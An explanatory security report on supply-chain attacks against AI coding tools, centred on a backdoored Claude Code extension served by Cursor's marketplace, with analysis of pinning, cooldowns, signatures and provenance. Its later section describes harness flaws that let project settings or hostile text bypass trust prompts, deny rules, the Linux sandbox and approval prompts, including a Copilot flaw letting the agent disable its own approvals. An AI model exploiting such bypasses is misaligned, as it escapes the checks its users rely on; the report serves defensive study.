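Cursor is based on VS Code but runs its own extension marketplace, where users can get Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this marketplace served a backdoored copy of the extension on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The copy used Anthropic's genuine extension identifier (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*), so users had no reason to suspect it from its name.

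Many users probably received the backdoored extension without doing anything unusual. Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes a setting, the chief technology officer of Phorion, the security company that found the backdoor, told Ars Technica (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). According to Phorion's analysis, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user didn't open Claude Code.

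Cursor's figure of "at most 5,000 users" covers everyone who requested the affected files from the marketplace that day, some of whom may have received a clean copy.

### How much access did the attacker get?

The code first added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely, and tried to turn SSH on. It also left a background job that tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute. The attacker received a report on whether the backdoor was in place and a description of the machine. The description included the user's name, the email address in their Git settings, and the names, but not the contents, of environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

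The attempt to turn on SSH failed for most users because it required administrator rights, which an editor extension rarely has. Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to most of the Windows and Mac machines. Hall also found mistakes in the code, which on a typical Mac misread an error message and never tried to turn on SSH.

But Hall warns against relying on those mistakes, because Macs with remote login already enabled were open to the attacker. Developers are probably more likely than most people to have enabled it. The extension also ran with the user's permissions from the start, so the attacker could have written it to copy source code and keys immediately. The attacker's choices and errors are much of the reason the known harm was low.

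### Was there also a genuine 2.1.312?

Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. On 30 October, Cursor added 2.1.312. The corrected notice, titled *セキュリティに関するお知らせ* in its Japanese edition, also reassigns one content hash from the Windows copy of 2.1.313 to 2.1.312. Anyone who had searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed an infected machine.

The tampered 2.1.312 very likely shared its number with a genuine Anthropic release, though the companies' statements don't fully confirm this. Cursor describes the files as modified copies of Anthropic's extension and says the people at risk had requested "specific cached versions" of it. This suggests that the attacker replaced copies of existing releases rather than inventing new version numbers. Hall also mentions npm and VS Code releases numbered 2.1.313, which is further evidence for that version.

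If so, two colleagues could both have had version 2.1.312 installed, one copy clean and the other with a backdoor. They could have told the copies apart only by checking the files or their hashes.

### Who was responsible?

In the first days it looked as if Anthropic might have been hacked, but the company denied it. Phorion's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace, and one independent researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026) cites an Anthropic engineer, whose statement The Register reported, as saying that an attacker with access to Cursor's marketplace had put the altered extension there. The engineer also wrote that the attacker had not got into Anthropic's systems or its employees' laptops.

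Cursor agreed from the first day that Anthropic had not made the malicious version, but did not explain how it had reached the marketplace. Microsoft's findings also supported Anthropic, showing that the bad files had never appeared on Microsoft's own marketplace or in Anthropic's npm package. People who got Claude Code from either source were therefore not at risk from this attack.

Cursor disclosed the cause of the attack on 13 November (Le Monde Informatique, *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque*, 2026). The attack began when someone obtained an access key from Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks. The key could only read files in one shared store, so losing it seemed fairly harmless.

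The store, however, held recordings of Cursor's coding agent at work, mostly from 2025, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). Some recordings still contained credentials. The attacker used these to get into Cursor's internal services and eventually to place the tampered files in the marketplace's cache, which holds ready-made copies to send to users. Rojas quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker put the files there "directly", so the attacker did not need Anthropic's account. This resolves the early dispute in Anthropic's favour.

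Cursor says the recordings exposed fewer than 0.05% of its users, and that the attacker obtained API credentials from fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Even one working credential can be enough for an attacker to get into another system.

Fireworks lost the key, but Cursor also contributed to the result by sharing recordings that still contained credentials. Some of those credentials led towards a system that delivers software to users.

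The start of the chain was still unknown in mid-November. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks had found someone misusing its internal credentials on 6 October, 23 days before the attack on the marketplace, and had not explained how the credentials leaked. Fireworks suffered a second intrusion on 24 October. Uber and Notion also traced data thefts to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the companies had confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three cases.

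### Why a clean version did not undo the harm

Anthropic released a clean version of the extension, 2.1.314, several hours after the malicious copy appeared. Automatic updates could then replace the malicious version with the clean one. But neither updating nor uninstalling the extension would remove the backdoor, because the malicious code had put the attacker's key and the background job elsewhere on the machine, outside the extension's own files.

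An automatic update could even make the problem harder to find. Someone who checked the version number the next morning would see 2.1.314 and might conclude they had never had the bad version.

Cursor published scripts that look for the attacker's key and remove what the malicious code installed. It also advised affected users to isolate the machine, consider rebuilding it, and use a different computer to replace any credentials the machine could reach. The hosting company took the attacker's server offline, so the background job could no longer connect to it, but this did not recover information already sent.

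Cursor shut down the whole marketplace, checked that the attacker had not changed other extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. Rojas reports that after tracing the cause, Cursor also deactivated the key it had given Fireworks and stopped using the company to run its models.

### The cases side by side

The attacks on AI tools lasted hours or days, while the older ones lasted weeks or months. This is partly because security companies now scan new packages on public registries within minutes of release. Many of the recent attackers also wanted to steal a lot quickly, or made mistakes that gave them away. The table includes only attacks that somebody found, and a careful attacker who targeted a few people through a vendor's own download server, as in the Notepad++ case, would be much harder to spot.

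| Case | What the attacker took over | What reached users | Time live or unnoticed | Reach | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc (NotPetya), 2017 | The update server | A backdoor, then a destructive program | More than ten weeks | Companies worldwide; about $10 billion in damage | Victims, when NotPetya struck |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build machine | A signed backdoor | Almost nine months | Up to 18,000 customers | FireEye |
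| Notepad++, 2025 | The website's hosting company | Malware for chosen targets | About six months | A small, selected group | Outside security researchers |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A token in the build settings | An instruction to delete files and cloud resources | About six days | An extension with over 950,000 installs; no known harm | Security researchers |
| Nx, August 2025 | An npm publishing token | A credential thief that used installed AI agents | Four to five and a half hours | 2,349 secrets made public | A user |
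| Cline, February 2026 | An npm publishing token | An unwanted copy of OpenClaw | About eight hours | About 4,000 downloads | Microsoft saw a rise in OpenClaw installs |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A PyPI token, through a tampered scanner | A credential thief | A few hours | About 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes | A developer whose computer ran out of memory |
| axios, March 2026 | The lead maintainer's npm account | A remote-control program | About three hours | At least 135 machines seen by Huntress | Automated scanners |
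| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | The marketplace's cache | A backdoor that mostly failed | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Phorion |

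## How far do pins, waiting periods and signatures protect against a malicious release?

Most of the malicious releases that reached users of AI tools in 2025 and 2026 were public for less than a day. Users who pinned a version, or waited a few days before installing a new one, would usually have avoided them. Signature checks can reject a bad file even on the day it is released. All of these defences have gaps, but an attack that gets past one may still fail against another.

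### Pins and transitive dependencies

Most software relies on other people's packages, called dependencies. Developers choose their direct dependencies, and automatically get the packages those depend on, called transitive dependencies. Developers who pin often pin only the direct ones.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured what this kind of pin achieves on npm, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub. With an npm option that ignores everything published after a given date, the study reconstructed which packages each project would have received at five points between September 2022 and September 2023. It did this once with the developers' own version rules, most of which floated, and once with every direct dependency pinned.

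| Average per project | Developers' own rules (mostly floating) | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Floating links between packages | 432.35 | 427.83 |

With pins, projects had 27% more vulnerable dependencies and 47% more outdated ones. This drawback was expected, but the protection from pinning was much smaller than expected. A malicious update can arrive through any floating link, which is a rule in one package that accepts new versions of another. Pinning removed only about 1% of these links. The typical GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, so other people had written most of the rules.

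The study assumes that nobody updates a pin by hand all year, so a team that reviews its pins every month should have fewer vulnerable and outdated packages than the study's figures suggest. Regular reviews would help less with the floating links, because a team can't change the version rules inside other people's packages.

A small invented project shows how a pinned package can still bring in floating ones:

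```
my-project
├── web-client      pinned at 1.4.0
│   └── parser      any 2.x from 2.3 upwards
└── parser          pinned at 2.1.0
    └── text-utils  any 1.x
```

The developer has pinned both direct dependencies, web-client and parser. But web-client accepts any recent version of parser. If an attacker publishes a malicious parser 2.9.1, the next fresh installation will include it, even though web-client hasn't changed.

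Pinning parser to version 2.1.0 also makes npm install two copies of it, because 2.1.0 is too old for web-client. If the developer had accepted any 2.x version, npm could have installed one recent copy for both uses. The old copy depends on text-utils, which newer versions of parser no longer use, and text-utils floats. The pins still reduce the number of floating links in this project from three to two, but in a large project, duplicates like this can add more floating links than the pins remove.

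He and colleagues estimated the project size at which pinning stops reducing the number of floating links. In their model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of that number by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n), where n is the number of packages in the project. A project with 50 packages would have about 17% fewer floating links after pinning, and one with 2,000 would have about 12% more. The benefit disappears at 498 packages (the rounded figures here give a slightly lower number), and 26% of the GitHub projects in the study were above that threshold.

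These numbers measure opportunities for an attack. The study treats every floating link as equally risky, but one neglected package may be far easier to take over than any of a hundred well-guarded ones.

### Lock files and coordinated pinning

A lock file avoids much of this problem because it pins the transitive dependencies too. He and colleagues recommend one for any finished application, and about 44% of the GitHub projects had one. The simulation used each project's list of direct dependencies, so its results apply to people who pin without a lock file.

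Lock files don't cover every install. On npm, a package's lock file doesn't affect people who install that package. Commands that install a tool for one-off use also bypass the project's lock file, as the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) points out in *Dependency cooldowns*. After the axios attack, many teams searched their lock files and installed packages for the malicious versions, but Nassri (2026) warned in *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise* that this would reveal only part of their exposure.

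He et al. also tested whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. They simulated attacks on the 1,000 npm packages whose takeover would do the most damage. With no defence, an average attack reached 1.93% of all npm downloads. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, the spread fell by about 30%. It fell by about 75% if those maintainers could also pin their transitive dependencies and pass the pins on to their users, which npm did not allow.

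This is a best case because it assumes that the 100 maintainers review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one, and that a malicious release stays available long enough for their caution to matter. The researchers cite an earlier average of 209 days, but npm removed the malicious axios in about three hours. They acknowledge that faster removal makes all forms of pinning less valuable.

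### Why a bundled harness is different

These results carry over poorly to a harness that is installed as one finished program, as Claude Code is with Anthropic's installer. The vendor has already chosen and built in the components, so the user's computer doesn't have to select versions of them. Pinning the program fixes all of its built-in components, and the 498-package threshold doesn't apply.

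With a bundled harness, the risk of a malicious component lies mainly in the vendor's build system. OpenAI's signing workflow, for example, downloaded and ran the malicious axios release. Users who pin a bundled harness rely on the vendor to have avoided such packages when building that version.

The study is more relevant to the software around the harness than to the harness itself. For example, one developer got the malicious LiteLLM release through an MCP server, and pinning Cursor would not have prevented that.

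Agents also install packages as they work, and a pin on the harness doesn't control any of them. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by Bloom Security, which sells protection against such attacks. On a typical computer in the large organisations it studied, agents installed about 70 packages a month, and on developers' machines the figure could approach 350. Neither figure includes transitive dependencies.

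### How a waiting period works

A cooldown makes a tool wait until a new version has been public for a set time before installing it. The tool ignores versions that are too recent and chooses the newest of the rest. On 31 March 2026, a tool with a three-day cooldown would have ignored axios 1.14.1 and offered an older version. npm removed 1.14.1 well before it was three days old.

Without a cooldown, automatic tools can spread a malicious release faster than people can react. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes dependency updates, added the malicious axios release to one public project five minutes after the attacker uploaded it, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories that switched to a malicious version during the attack.

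In July 2026 GitHub gave Dependabot a default cooldown of three days. Projects can choose a different period or turn the cooldown off, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*. Security updates skip it.

Dependabot uses GitHub's public database of known flaws to identify security updates, so an attacker can't skip the waiting period just by calling a malicious release a security fix. But a genuine fix that the vendor hasn't announced, such as Anthropic's fix for Plugin4Shell, also has to wait.

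### The review of 21 incidents

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports the three-day default with a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. A cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases among them. GitHub cites the attacks on axios and ua-parser-js, another JavaScript package, which both ended within hours.

The review is probably the blog post *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, whose list of cases and conclusions closely match GitHub's description. The post finds that a seven-day wait would likely have blocked 11 of the attacks and shortened users' exposure in two more. If it is the same review, those 11 are just over half of the 21 incidents. The post says that it "isn't a controlled study".

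The result depends on which incidents are in the list. One is Log4Shell, an accidental flaw that cooldowns weren't designed to stop, and leaving it out makes waiting look slightly better. But the list can include only attacks that were discovered, so it probably contains too few long, quiet ones. The sample is also tiny compared with the more than 6,500 reports of malicious npm packages added to GitHub's database in the year to May 2026.

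Schneider reaches a similar conclusion from more recent attacks. In May 2026, for example, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft Python package, within 35 minutes. Microsoft withdrew them about two hours after the first upload. Schneider recommends a seven-day wait and describes it as free, but it also delays any improvement or fix that doesn't count as a security update.

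Good evidence supports cooldowns against one common attack, in which someone steals a publisher's access, releases a malicious version and loses that access within hours. A three-day cooldown is ample for this. Whether a different delay would be better depends on how much harm late fixes cause, which needs to be assessed separately.

### Can an attacker wait too?

A backdoor that stays dormant can outlast a cooldown, as the one in SolarWinds' software would have done. In the 21-incident review, the attacks on the JavaScript package event-stream and the testing service Codecov each lasted about two months. GitHub acknowledges that its cooldown does little against attacks like these. As more people adopt cooldowns, attackers have more reason to keep their malicious code dormant until the cooldown ends.

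Waiting gives others time to discover the attack, though. Scanners can examine a dormant release's code without running it, and the real maintainer may notice a release they didn't make. In the durabletask attack, the malicious versions appeared with no matching activity in the project's code repository, which would have looked odd even if the code had done nothing for a month. SolarWinds shows that a patient attacker can avoid these checks, but many of the recent attackers had only a stolen token and probably couldn't count on keeping it.

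### Does somebody else have to install it first?

Another objection is that a cooldown works only because less careful people install the release first and are compromised. If everyone waited three days, perhaps nobody would notice the problem until the third day.

Automated scanners weaken this objection because they can inspect a release before anyone uses it. In the axios attack, they flagged the malicious component within minutes. But Datadog, whose free GuardDog tool scans npm and Python packages, warns that such tools find malicious code only when they have rules for the signs the attacker leaves, so they may miss a new technique.

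Users, rather than scanners, noticed the Nx and LiteLLM attacks on AI tools. If everybody had waited to install the new releases, both attacks might have stayed hidden for longer, but they would have done far less damage in the meantime because few people would have been running the code. In practice, some people will always install new releases at once, including security researchers working on isolated machines.

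Registries can also scan a release before it becomes public. npm lets maintainers stage a release, which means uploading it for approval before publication. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that maintainers can now approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished. This check doesn't depend on anyone else installing the release first, but it can miss the same kinds of malware as other scanners.

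### Does age make a release safer?

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, objects that a package's age does not show whether it is safe. That is literally true, since a malicious file does not become safe with time. Age is useful only as a rough sign that other people have had a chance to examine the file.

Some releases get much more scrutiny than others during a waiting period. Thousands of people and several security companies may look at a popular npm package within three days. A plugin with 40 users may get no attention in that time, so the same waiting period protects its users much less. Programs that a vendor distributes from its own server may also get less outside scanning than packages on a public registry.

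### When no new version appears

Cooldowns also don't protect against attacks that change an existing version. On 24 June 2026 an attacker took over codfish/semantic-release-action, a component that projects use to automate their releases. According to Schneider, the attacker moved 23 existing version tags to point to malicious code. Projects that used those tags ran the malicious code the next time their workflows started. A cooldown would not have delayed it, because no new release appeared.

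This attack would have gotten past a pin to a version tag but not a pin to a content hash. Protecting against both kinds of attack requires pinning the current version by hash and waiting before choosing the next one.

A cooldown applies only to updates made through the tool that enforces it. Dependabot's cooldown doesn't affect a developer who types an install command or a harness that updates itself. Homebrew introduced a one-day delay for some software from npm and PyPI in April 2026, but Schneider notes that it excludes casks, which are ready-made applications. The delay evidently doesn't cover Codex, which can reach Homebrew within minutes of its release.

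### What a code signature proves

Code signing uses a pair of linked keys. The publisher signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it.

A signature check protects users when an attacker controls the server that distributes the software but doesn't have the publisher's private key. For example, a proper check would have rejected the files that the Notepad++ attackers sent.

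A valid signature doesn't show that the code is safe or that the publisher meant to release it. The signature on SolarWinds' backdoored program was valid because the attackers had changed the program before the company signed it.

An ordinary signature also doesn't show that a file is current. Suppose a vendor releases version 5 with a serious flaw and fixes it in version 6. An attacker who controls the download server could keep offering version 5, and its signature would still be valid.

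### How The Update Framework limits the damage

The Update Framework is a public design for update systems, which developers can build into their own software. It aims to keep users safe even if attackers get into the download server or steal some of the keys. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role says which keys the other roles can use. Its owners keep these keys offline and can require several people to sign a change.
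- The targets role signs the list of genuine files and their hashes.
- The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine parts of different releases.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the server and steals the timestamp key, which has to be online because the system uses it so often. The attacker still can't add a malicious program, because the targets key is stored somewhere else. The owners can also use the root keys to replace the stolen key.

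Each signed statement has an expiry date, after which the updater rejects it. An attacker who blocks new releases can therefore keep users on an old version only until the statements expire, and then the updater reports a problem. Statements also have version numbers, and the updater refuses any older than those it has already seen, which prevents an attacker from moving a user back to a flawed release. A user who pins an old version accepts the same flaws, but does so knowingly and can change the decision.

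The Update Framework protects well against an attack on a download server, such as the 2017 attack on M.E.Doc's update server, as long as the attacker can't reach the offline keys. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the vendor itself would have added the backdoored program to the list of genuine files, and every signature would have been correct.

### Provenance and trusted publishing

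Provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a release. It covers an earlier stage than a code signature. A user who checks it can reject a file that someone built on a private computer and uploaded with a stolen password.

npm creates these records through a feature called trusted publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. A maintainer first tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges this for permission to publish that lasts only minutes. According to GitHub (2025), every package published this way includes proof of its source and build environment.

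Trusted publishing's short-lived permission is a real improvement because it leaves no long-lived token for attackers to steal and use later from anywhere. Several of the attacks on AI tools relied on such tokens. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx, another Python package, to a token exposed through the tampered Trivy scanner. But even with trusted publishing, an attacker who gets inside the approved workflow can still publish, and the release will have a valid record.

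### Valid records for malicious releases

This happened to TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript packages, on 11 May 2026. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for software builds, describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change to the project. An automatic workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code placed tampered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used.
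3. When the release workflow ran, it loaded the tampered files. They read the identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package versions.

The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who compared them with the expected values would have found no difference. The records couldn't show that an attacker had interfered with the build.

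According to SLSA, a build system that met its third level would have prevented this attack. At that level, one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the signing keys. npm's provenance meets only the second level, which doesn't require these protections. The third level doesn't help if an attacker changes the source code and the build system then builds it faithfully, which is roughly how Amazon Q's malicious extension was produced.

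On 1 June 2026, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the checks accepted them because npm trusted a workflow with a particular filename, whichever branch it was on. The attackers put a fake workflow with that name on temporary branches and never touched the protected main branch. The provenance records named the temporary branches, so a rule accepting releases only from the main branch would have rejected the malicious versions. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

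Provenance didn't help against the malicious TanStack packages, but a cooldown would have. Maintainers and npm withdrew the packages within hours, according to Schneider, so anyone with a three-day wait would have avoided them.

Other safeguards can help against a hijacked build or account. Both of the TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA suggests an alert for any release that comes from a failed run. If the source code is public and the build gives the same result each time, independent groups can also build the program themselves and compare the result with the official one. The two should differ if an attacker tampered with the official build. InfoQ (2026) reports that npm now blocks changes for 72 hours after someone changes a high-impact account's email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner of a stolen account time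 to respond.

### The npm trusted-publishing flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing also had a flaw, discovered by Bloom Security, that let an attacker become the authorised publisher without stealing anything (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

npm identified each trusted repository by its name, for example "owner/project". GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, which was included in the identity token, but npm didn't check it. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, its old name could become available. Someone else could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package.

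Bloom tested the whole attack on its own packages, and it worked. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. A malicious release would also have had a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository, which had the name that npm was configured to trust.

GitHub already knew that reused names were a risk when Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June. In April 2026, it had begun adding permanent numbers to the part of the identity token that cloud providers check, at least for new repositories (GitHub, 2026). It announced its fix for the npm flaw on 2 October.

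A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless someone uses it to publish. The first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it also tied configurations that maintainers had used before the change to their repositories' permanent identities. Nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the flaw.

Pins and cooldowns would still have offered some protection, because the attacker could publish new versions but couldn't replace the files of old ones. Provenance checks alone would not have protected users.

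### The defences applied to attacks on AI tools

The attack on Cursor's marketplace is the hardest to judge. Heaton argues that an 11-hour wait would have stopped it. But the attacker probably replaced copies of genuine releases, so the wait might have been counted from the genuine release date, which could have let a tampered file through. The affected versions were probably at most a few days old, in which case a three-day wait would still have avoided them. A version pin would have kept an installed copy of the extension unchanged, but a new computer using the same pin could have downloaded a tampered copy unless something also checked the hash.

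Table entries that name a person give that person's judgement. The others are inferences from how each attack worked and how long it lasted, because nobody has tested the defences against the original attacks. The column on waiting assumes that the installation tool enforces the delay.

| Attack | Pin | Three-day wait | Signature or provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Works if the extension can't update itself | Fails, because the release was public for about six days | Fails, because Amazon's own process published the release |
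| Nx, August 2025 | Works with a lock file, except where Nx Console fetched the newest version | Works, according to Schneider | Provenance could help if earlier releases had it and users required it |
| Cline, February 2026 | Works | Works, because the release was public for about eight hours | Little help, because Cline adopted build-system identity checks only afterwards |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Works only if it covers transitive dependencies | Works, according to Schneider | Provenance could help if earlier releases had it and users required it |
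| axios, March 2026 | Works only if it covers transitive dependencies | Probably works, according to Schneider | Provenance could help if earlier releases had it and users required it |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | Works for an installed copy; a new download also needs a hash check | Works, according to Heaton, if the affected versions were recent enough | Works if the editor checks for a signature that only Anthropic can make |

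## Which security holes stay open when a harness is frozen?

A team that freezes a harness keeps its security flaws, including those that nobody has found yet. Vendors publish security advisories for many of the flaws they fix, listing the affected versions and the version with the fix. Anthropic had published 30 advisories for Claude Code by 25 June 2026 and rated 24 of them high severity, according to goard, a website for browsing GitHub projects.

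Most of these flaws are in the part of the harness that controls what the model may do. Pik (2026), in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, explains that this part is hard to get right because it has to predict what a command, settings file or file path will do on the user's machine before allowing it. Each fix corrects a wrong prediction, and new features keep adding things to predict.

### Four kinds of flaw

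| Kind of flaw | Example | Affected versions | Fixed in | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs before the user trusts a folder | Codex CLI, CVE-2025-61260 | Before 0.23.0 | 0.23.0, 20 August 2025 | 1 December 2025 |
| A permission rule fails to apply | Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | Before 2.1.7 | 2.1.7, January 2026 | 6 February 2026 |
| Credentials leak | Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Before 2.0.65 | 2.0.65, December 2025 | 20 January 2026 |
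| Tool settings change after approval | Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | 1.2.4 and earlier | 1.3, 29 July 2025 | Early August 2025 |

Projects can contain settings and scripts, so a harness should ask whether the user trusts a new folder before acting on anything inside it. The security company Check Point found that when a user launched Codex in a project with its own Codex settings, Codex immediately started the programs listed in them.

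At least seven of Anthropic's 30 advisories describe flaws of this kind, judging by the summaries in stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one from March 2026. A project's settings could put Claude Code into a mode that skips permission prompts, and the question about trust never appeared.

The problem was still widespread in September 2026, when Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Git settings inside a project could make the agent run a program chosen by the attacker. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) reports that this happened during routine startup checks, before any approval prompt. The attack worked on projects opened from a zip file or shared folder, but not on projects cloned with Git. Four of the eight flaws had no patch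 at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), so users with automatic updates were as exposed to those four as users who pinned their versions.

**Permission rules.** A deny rule names files that the agent must not read. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), Claude Code could still read such a file through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. Anthropic had already fixed a very similar fault in version 1.0.120, which it made public in October 2025. In Gemini CLI, if a user had allowed one harmless command, the program could also run a longer, harmful command that began the same way. Google fixed this in version 0.1.14 on 25 July 2025, and the security company Tracebit published the details three days later.

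**Leaked credentials.** GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes how a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. These requests went out before the program asked whether the user trusted the project, and they could include the user's API key, which gives access to a paid Anthropic account. Updating stops the leak, but anyone who opened such a project also has to replace the key.

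**Settings that change after approval.** Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server the first time a project included one, then remembered the approval by the server's name. Anyone who could edit the project could later change the command behind that name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking. Version 1.3 asks again after any change. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a related flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, which let the agent turn off its own approval prompts by changing the editor's settings.

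Some flaws fit none of these groups. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* lists a 2026 flaw in a task board that Cline's command-line program uses. Any website the developer visited could connect to the board, read the agent's messages and send it new prompts. Claude Code's editor extensions also accepted connections from websites until June 2025.

### Ninety days on Claude Code 2.0.31

Suppose a team read Anthropic's advisory of 20 November 2025, installed the fixed version it listed, Claude Code 2.0.31, and froze it for 90 days. By 18 February 2026, Anthropic had published nine more advisories. Seven described flaws still present in 2.0.31, and the other two described flaws that version had already fixed. The table combines dates and severity ratings from goard with version numbers from stack.watch.

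| Published | Day of the freeze | Severity | What the flaw allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 61 | Moderate | A project could obtain the user's API key | 2.0.65 |
| 3 February | 75 | High | Commands could run without the confirmation prompt | 2.0.72 |
| 3 February | 75 | High | The agent could write files outside the project, for users of the Zsh shell | 2.0.74 |
| 6 February | 78 | High | The agent could write to protected folders without confirmation | 2.0.57 |
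| 6 February | 78 | High | The agent could get around limits on writing files in "accept edits" mode | 2.0.55 |
| 6 February | 78 | High | Code in the Linux sandbox could arrange to run outside it at the next start | 2.1.2 |
| 6 February | 78 | Low | The agent could read files covered by a deny rule | 2.1.7 |

No advisory applied to the frozen version for the first 60 days, so the freeze would have looked harmless. Seven advisories that did apply then appeared in less than three weeks. The newest of the fixes had shipped in January, so users with automatic updates normally had all seven fixes before the February advisories appeared.

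The count overstates the danger for many users. The Zsh flaw exposed only people who use Zsh, and the sandbox flaw exposed only those who relied on the Linux sandbox. At least three of the seven also required an attacker to get hostile text in front of the model, for example through a web page or a stranger's project, which is much harder when a team's agent reads only the team's own code. Most of the advisories also list only the version that fixed the flaw, so the count is based on the assumption that 2.0.31 already had all seven.

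Exposure also depends on when a team freezes. A team that froze version 2.1.7 on 6 February 2026 would have faced only three applicable advisories in the next 90 days, one of them relevant only to shared Windows computers. It would also have avoided the flaw described in OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77*, which gave projects another way to bypass the trust prompt. That flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, according to stack.watch, so users who kept updating had it for a while.

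Anthropic's list also omits three Claude Code flaws that received CVE numbers on 6 April 2026. vuln.today's *Claude Code* page, which tracks CVE records, lists public exploit code for all three and no patch for any.

### Fixes without an advisory

Advisories leave out many security fixes. Pik reviewed every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026 and found more than thirty security-relevant fixes. Anthropic published five advisories in that period, two of them about its desktop app.

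Pik describes eight of the fixes in detail. All eight appear in the changelog, the public list of changes in each release, but none matches the title of an advisory that Anthropic had published by 25 June. Two of them would worry a company that relies on central rules:

- Before version 2.1.154, released on 28 May, one badly written entry in a company's policy on MCP servers made Claude Code discard the whole policy without a warning. A server that the company thought it had blocked could have been available for weeks.
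- Before version 2.1.153, released the same day, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) could bring in an MCP server that the policy forbade.

Another fix, in version 2.1.162, stopped the agent's search tools from returning the contents of files that a deny rule barred the agent from reading.

Pik writes that the changelog is the only notice users get. This seems right for these eight flaws but is too strong as a general claim, because Anthropic publishes advisories for some flaws. Pik's employer, Backslash, sells software that tracks which harness versions a company runs, so it benefits when companies worry about old ones. The fixes are easy to check in Anthropic's changelog, though, and Backslash reproduced several of the flaws on older versions.

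Other vendors also fix security flaws without announcing them, as Anthropic did with Plugin4Shell. Anomaly makes OpenCode, a popular open-source harness. At the end of August 2026, Pillar Security reported a flaw in OpenCode that let a malicious MCP server run code on a Windows user's machine while the user was connecting to it. Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", according to Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, and Anomaly nevertheless fixed it in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, with no advisory and no CVE number. Without a CVE number, security scanners would not have warned anyone still running an affected version.

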